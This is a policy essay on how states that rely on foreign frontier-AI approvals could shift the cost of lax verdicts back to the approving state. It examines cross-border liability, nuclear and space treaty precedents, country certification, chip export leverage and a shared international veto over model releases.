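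### States without a testing institute

Most countries have nothing like AISI. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI risks. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Some governments may be better prepared than they look, because public information can miss confidential work. But a small state outside the sample is unlikely to be far ahead of those in it.

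A small state could begin with the harms it can prevent by itself. Its officials could check whether a medical chatbot gives correct advice in local languages, or whether a model handles the country's benefit rules properly. They could run these tests on the product on sale and keep it out of clinics and ministries if it failed.

Tools for more ambitious tests are free. AISI has published the Playbook, a guide with links to open-source code, for anyone from a single researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation building its own testing institute. A few specialists could use it to examine open models, whose weights they can download without permission. The guide doesn't include access to unreleased American models, or the expertise in biology and computer security that the most serious tests require.

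For those tests a small state will have to rely on other countries' results, but it can choose which ones to trust. Agreement between institutes from countries with different commercial interests is stronger evidence than several approvals from countries with the same interests. The state should also check that the institutes did their own work, just as Britain's drug regulator accepts a foreign approval only if the foreign regulator did a full review. It could send a few officials to work for a time at an established institute, which would help them judge whether a reassuring report is sound.

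Another option is to hire a tester, as The Gambia did for Indian medicines. A group of small states could jointly appoint an AI auditor and buy only models it had examined to an agreed level of assurance, without creating a new international body with its own right of access. Refusing a model would not stop people abroad from misusing it, but the threat of lost sales would give the developer a reason to cooperate. A developer might not accept an audit for one small market, but it might for twenty that requested the same audit, if its home government allowed the auditor in.

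## Can the cost of a lax AI verdict be put back on the approving state?

A relying state that tests a frontier model and dislikes the result has no power over its release. It would have some influence if the approving state had more to lose from a mistake, or could not decide alone. Other states might make the approving state or its companies pay for harm abroad, close their markets to states with weak oversight, or demand a say in the decision. Compensation after a disaster helps the victims, but it can prevent harm only if the approving state expects to pay when it makes its decision.

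### Paying for harm abroad

In the earlier example, the approving state had a risk threshold of 5 percent, because it gained 100 and stood to lose 2,000. If it also expected to pay for the other state's loss of 2,000, its threshold would fall to 2.5 percent. With ten such states to compensate, it would fall below 0.5 percent. But with only one such state and a one in ten chance of having to pay, the threshold would still be about 4.5 percent.

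The government doesn't have to be the one that pays. If an American developer has to compensate people in Kenya, the money leaves the American economy, which gives a regulator that cares about national industry a reason to take notice. Boeing's case shows that this can happen. In 2021, as part of an agreement with US prosecutors, the company promised $500 million to the families of those killed in the two 737 MAX crashes, most of whom were not American. Boeing could afford the sum, and there was no doubt that it had made the aircraft.

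Victims of an AI model may find it harder to get that far. Tran explains that they would first have to establish which country's courts could hear the case and which country's law applied. They might then have to prove negligence in the design of a system that even its developer doesn't fully understand. The Australian mayor whom ChatGPT linked to a bribery scandal knew which company to blame, but the claim did not go ahead.

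Tran looks at compensation schemes for vaccines, nuclear power and other cross-border risks, and draws out four features that might suit AI:

- Strict liability makes a company pay without proof of fault. This helps victims of an opaque technology but may discourage useful products.
- Channelling directs all claims to one party, such as the operator of a nuclear plant. Victims know whom to sue, but that party may be a small firm that built on someone else's model. Germany and Austria objected to channelling in the nuclear negotiations, partly because it lets other negligent parties escape.
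- A compensation fund can pay when the cause is unclear or the damage appears slowly. If taxpayers finance it, the public bears the losses while companies keep the profits.
- International pooling spreads the largest losses among countries, but rival states may refuse to join.

Tran doesn't propose a specific scheme, because the political obstacles to a binding one are so large. How well a scheme would prevent harm depends mainly on who pays. Strict liability for developers would raise the cost of a lax verdict to the country where they are based. A fund with equal contributions from all states could lower that cost, since foreigners would pay for part of the approving state's mistake. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Covax, WHO and UNICEF ran no-fault schemes for people injured by vaccines, including in countries with weak courts. These schemes suited products that the world needed quickly,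 but they spared manufacturers lawsuits, so they are a poor model for making an AI regulator stricter.

Governments have acknowledged the gap but haven't filled it. In the Paris Declaration, as published by Government.nl, policymakers "recognize the need" for laws to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they don't promise to pass any.

### When the developer cannot pay

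A catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion has no more financial reason to prevent a $16 trillion disaster than a $1 trillion one, because it can't lose more than it has. If it caused the larger disaster, the victims would bear the other $15 trillion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

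Friedman proposes that if a frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, its competitors would have to pay the remainder, each in proportion to its own riskiness. A formula would estimate riskiness from factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman borrows the idea from American insurance, where companies contribute to a fund that pays the customers of a failed insurer.

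Companies that might have to pay for each other's mistakes would have a reason to watch each other. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree on outside audits and perhaps insure each other, provided they follow good practice. They also know more about the technology than regulators do and can act faster.

A company might take more risks if its competitors will pay part of the bill. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company use up its own money first. But that could ruin the company best able to limit the damage, so Friedman also considers a fixed trigger for the competitors' payments, or treating those payments as loans that the company must repay.

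The plan would make an approving state somewhat more careful, because a single bad release could bankrupt its whole AI industry. But five companies worth $1 trillion each could cover less than a third of a $16 trillion loss, and their value would probably collapse after an AI catastrophe, when the claims arrived. Friedman also acknowledges that the plan works only if courts hold the responsible company liable.

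Friedman doesn't discuss victims in other countries. A legislature that adopted the plan could put its own citizens' claims first, in which case harm abroad would still count for little. The legislature might also cancel the debts rather than lose a whole industry. Foreign governments could try to seize the companies' assets on their own territory, but many of the most valuable assets are likely to be in the approving state.

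### Suing the state that gave the verdict

A government can usually pay more than a company, but foreigners can rarely force it to pay. Under customary international law, one country's courts do not normally hear claims against another country over acts of government, such as approving a product.

The approving state's own courts may not help either. In 1973 a fire aboard a Boeing 707 of the Brazilian airline Varig killed more than 120 people near Paris. The airline and relatives of the dead sued the United States, arguing that its aviation authority had negligently certified the aircraft. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had not permitted claims over such discretionary decisions. American law also excludes claims against the government that arise in a foreign country, so people harmed abroad by a model the United States had approved would face both barriers.

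An injured state could bring a claim itself, but an international court can hear the case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, based on the right to life and the precautionary principle. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action to prevent serious and irreversible harm. If other lawyers accepted the argument, governments could accuse a careless approving state of breaking the law as well as making a bad decision. But lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires, and a court would still need both states to accept its jurisdiction.

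States have accepted liability in advance for at least one technology. Under a 1972 treaty, a state must pay for damage on the ground caused by objects launched into space from its territory, even if a private company launched them and nobody was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada claimed. Some governments, including the American one, now require private launch companies to carry insurance to get a licence.

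The space treaty's approach to liability is close to what a relying state would want for AI, since the licensing authority has to consider who will pay before it approves anything. But its signatories could expect modest claims, and the United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to worry about the other's satellites. The leading AI states would be accepting a potentially enormous bill.

### When nobody can claim

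Liability depends on someone making a claim after the harm. It can't deter a disaster that kills the claimants or destroys the courts, because nobody expects to pay for it. It also fails in less extreme cases, such as when investigators never learn which model helped to design a pathogen, or when a third party alters an open model before using it.

One solution is to charge the approving state before any disaster. In the earlier example, the state approved a model with a 3 percent chance of disaster because its gain of 100 exceeded its own expected loss of 60. If it first had to pay the other state 60 to cover that state's expected loss, its total cost would be 120, and it would refuse approval. Because the state pays in advance, the charge would work even if the disaster left no survivors.

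Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect if the premiums reflected harm to foreigners. But private insurance works best for risks fairly predictable and limited in size, as Tran points out, and an AI catastrophe is neither. Someone would also have to estimate the 3 percent, and the approving state would have an incentive to argue for a lower figure. An advance charge would therefore need independent testers as well as a treaty.

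### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. A national authority licenses each plant, and an accident can contaminate countries that had no say in the licence. Those countries can't protect themselves by refusing nuclear power, just as a state can't protect itself from a foreign AI model by banning it.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours, and other countries learned of the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Radioactive material reached much of Europe and contaminated reindeer in Scandinavia. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from thousands of farms, the last of them until 2012. The worst harm was in the Soviet Union, where the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. Soviet officials had not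 been careful enough even though their own citizens were at risk, much as the FAA approved the MAX despite the danger to American passengers.

The Soviet Union paid other states nothing for the damage from Chernobyl. It belonged to neither of the two international conventions on nuclear liability, and no government sued it. Several governments compensated their own farmers instead.

Even if the Soviet Union had belonged to the nuclear liability conventions, the payments for Chernobyl would have been small compared with the losses. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make a plant's operator liable without proof of fault and concentrate claims in the courts of the country where the accident happened. According to Tran, the Paris system now provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state concerned and €300 million from the member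 states together. Belarus alone has estimated its losses from Chernobyl over 30 years at $235 billion. Its government had reasons to choose a high figure, but even a tenth of that would be more than ten times what the Paris system guarantees.

The Paris and Vienna conventions improved after Chernobyl. For decades they had operated separately, so an accident in a country that belonged to one did not automatically create liability to victims in a country that belonged to the other. A 1988 protocol linked them. Members of the Paris Convention later gave people 30 years to claim for injuries, because radiation can take that long to cause illness. Russia joined the Vienna Convention in 2005, but China remains outside both. These changes make victims more likely to receive something, but the sums are too small to much affect whether a state licenses a reactor.

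The early American nuclear industry is better evidence that liability can influence decisions in advance. Tran describes how companies were long reluctant to build reactors, partly because an accident could ruin them and no insurer would cover all the damage. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy only $50 million to $65 million of private insurance and guaranteed further compensation from the federal government. The Act gave victims a source of payment but also removed much of the fear that had held companies back. A government that wanted to lead in AI could do the same for its developers.

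The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, is meant to influence governments before an accident happens. Every three years, each member reports on the safety of its nuclear plants and answers questions from the others. A state planning a new plant must consult neighbours that could be affected by an accident and, if they ask, give them enough information to assess the danger for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable right to information about American models.

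Members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety can't close another member's plant or punish a state for a bad report. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed a stricter binding rule on reactor design, but in 2015 the members settled for a non-binding declaration. The prospect of questions from foreign experts may still encourage regulators to correct weaknesses early. It is hard to say how much, because Chernobyl also gave them a strong reason to improve.

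Foreign governments got some dangerous reactors closed by offering something in return. The EU made the closure of older Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership for Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria, and helped pay for it. Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 after the EU and the G7 group of rich countries promised aid. The offers gave these governments a reason to close plants that were still running. But these governments needed money or wanted to join the EU, and neither is true of the United States or China.

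### Certifying whole countries

Importing countries can also use trade to influence an approving state before anything goes wrong. Under the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose, members could ban an uncertified country's AI products and refuse to sell it specialised chips. To earn certification, a country might have to license large training projects, the companies that run them and the data centres they use.

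Aviation and shipping already work in a similar way. The FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's aviation authority doesn't meet ICAO standards. Ports can detain ships from countries that neglect international shipping rules. In both cases, a government faces consequences for weak oversight as soon as others notice it, even if there hasn't been an accident.

Suppose 40 of the approving state's gain of 100 came from foreign sales, which it would lose if it approved a model that exceeded an agreed limit. Its gain from such a model would fall to 60, and its risk threshold to 3 percent. The real penalty could be much larger. Certification applies to the whole country, so one lax verdict could make it lose the foreign sales of all its AI companies. But the larger the penalty, the more other countries might hesitate to impose it, especially if their own hospitals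 and banks relied on the products they would have to ban.

To address that hesitation, Trager and colleagues propose that a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then put its own certificate at risk, so enforcement would happen by default. The researchers admit that this arrangement would be harder to set up and could unravel, since other countries might follow if a few large markets left.

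The plan is weakest against the countries that matter most. *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a policy brief from the Dutch institute Clingendael, notes that the United States and China dominate frontier models and computing power. Trager and colleagues point out that powerful states share interests in aviation and nuclear power, which made the organisations in those fields easier to run, but that their interests in regulating AI diverge more.

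Restricting access to advanced chips is, in principle, the strongest way to put pressure on a state with lax AI regulation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. Many steps in the production of these chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each product covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that frontier models will continue to need enormous numbers of advanced chips, and acknowledges that the scheme would be less compelling if better algorithms or more dispersed training changed that.

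A ban on chip exports would do little to restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the leading AI chips. A Taiwanese company makes most of these chips and a Dutch company makes essential machines, but neither government is likely to cut off American developers, because Taiwan depends on American military support and the Dutch machines contain American technology. China is more exposed, but the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. A threat to withhold them would therefore influence China less than an offer to relax the restrictions in return for better oversight.

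The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models showed that the United States had more leverage than the countries importing its models. Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access because of an American decision in which Europe had no say. If an importing country threatens to stop buying American models, Washington could withdraw them first.

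Import bans could still have some effect on American developers, who want foreign customers and would be hurt by losing the whole European market. A ban would hurt companies less if they give their models away, as many Chinese companies do, although such companies may also sell services. Certification looks most useful for countries that host some AI development but depend on others for chips and customers. It could stop them from using lax rules to attract developers, which would be worthwhile even if the two leading states did not join.

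### A share in the decision

If other states can't make the leading states pay or fear for their markets, they could ask to share in the decision. A group of governments took a cautious step toward this in September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. It also urges UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

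Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed the call at its launch on 21 September, as did the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed the next day.

Canadian prime minister Mark Carney has separately proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*. The leaders and aides they interviewed saw the United States as reluctant to confront the risks of a technology that was driving its economic growth.

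The power to convene states is the part of the September text most likely to affect a particular verdict. If states met before a model's release, the approving state would have to explain to other governments why it thought the model safe while the decision was still open. That could make officials more careful, as the nuclear peer reviews may do. But the approving state could still go ahead despite any objections, and the other governments might not even know that a model had crossed the threshold unless the developer or its government told them.

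Inspectors could help with that, and many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Trager and colleagues see two problems with that model. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency's inspections check the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency built the same way would inspect the countries least likely to have a frontier model and exempt the leaders. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political. The United States and China can both veto the council's decisions.

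A body that could refuse a model would take the final decision away from the approving state, as the euro area did when it put its large banks under a common supervisor. In the two-state example, if the other state had a veto, it would accept a risk of only 0.5 percent without compensation, but the approving state could compensate it for accepting more. At a risk of 1 percent, the approving state expects a net gain of 80 and the other a net loss of 10, so an offer of 20, in money or in access to the model, would leave both better off. At 4 percent, the other state would need at least 70 to agree and the approving state would have only 20 to offer, so the model would stay unreleased. The two can strike a deal only when the risk is below their joint threshold of 2.75 percent.

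A veto would thus make the approving state pay, before release, for the danger it creates abroad, which liability usually fails to do. It would work less well with nearly 200 states, because any one of them could hold out for more. Trager and colleagues discuss alternatives such as weighted votes and permanent seats for the leading AI states, which might otherwise refuse to join. Those concessions would also give these states more say over verdicts on their own models.

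The best reason for Washington or Beijing to accept such a body is that each could be harmed by a model the other wrongly approves, and has no vote on that approval. If the American government let other countries refuse an American model, it would gain a say over Chinese ones. It could also hold back a dangerous model with less fear that China would release a similar one first. Each government would have to believe that the other was showing inspectors all its models, including unreleased ones.
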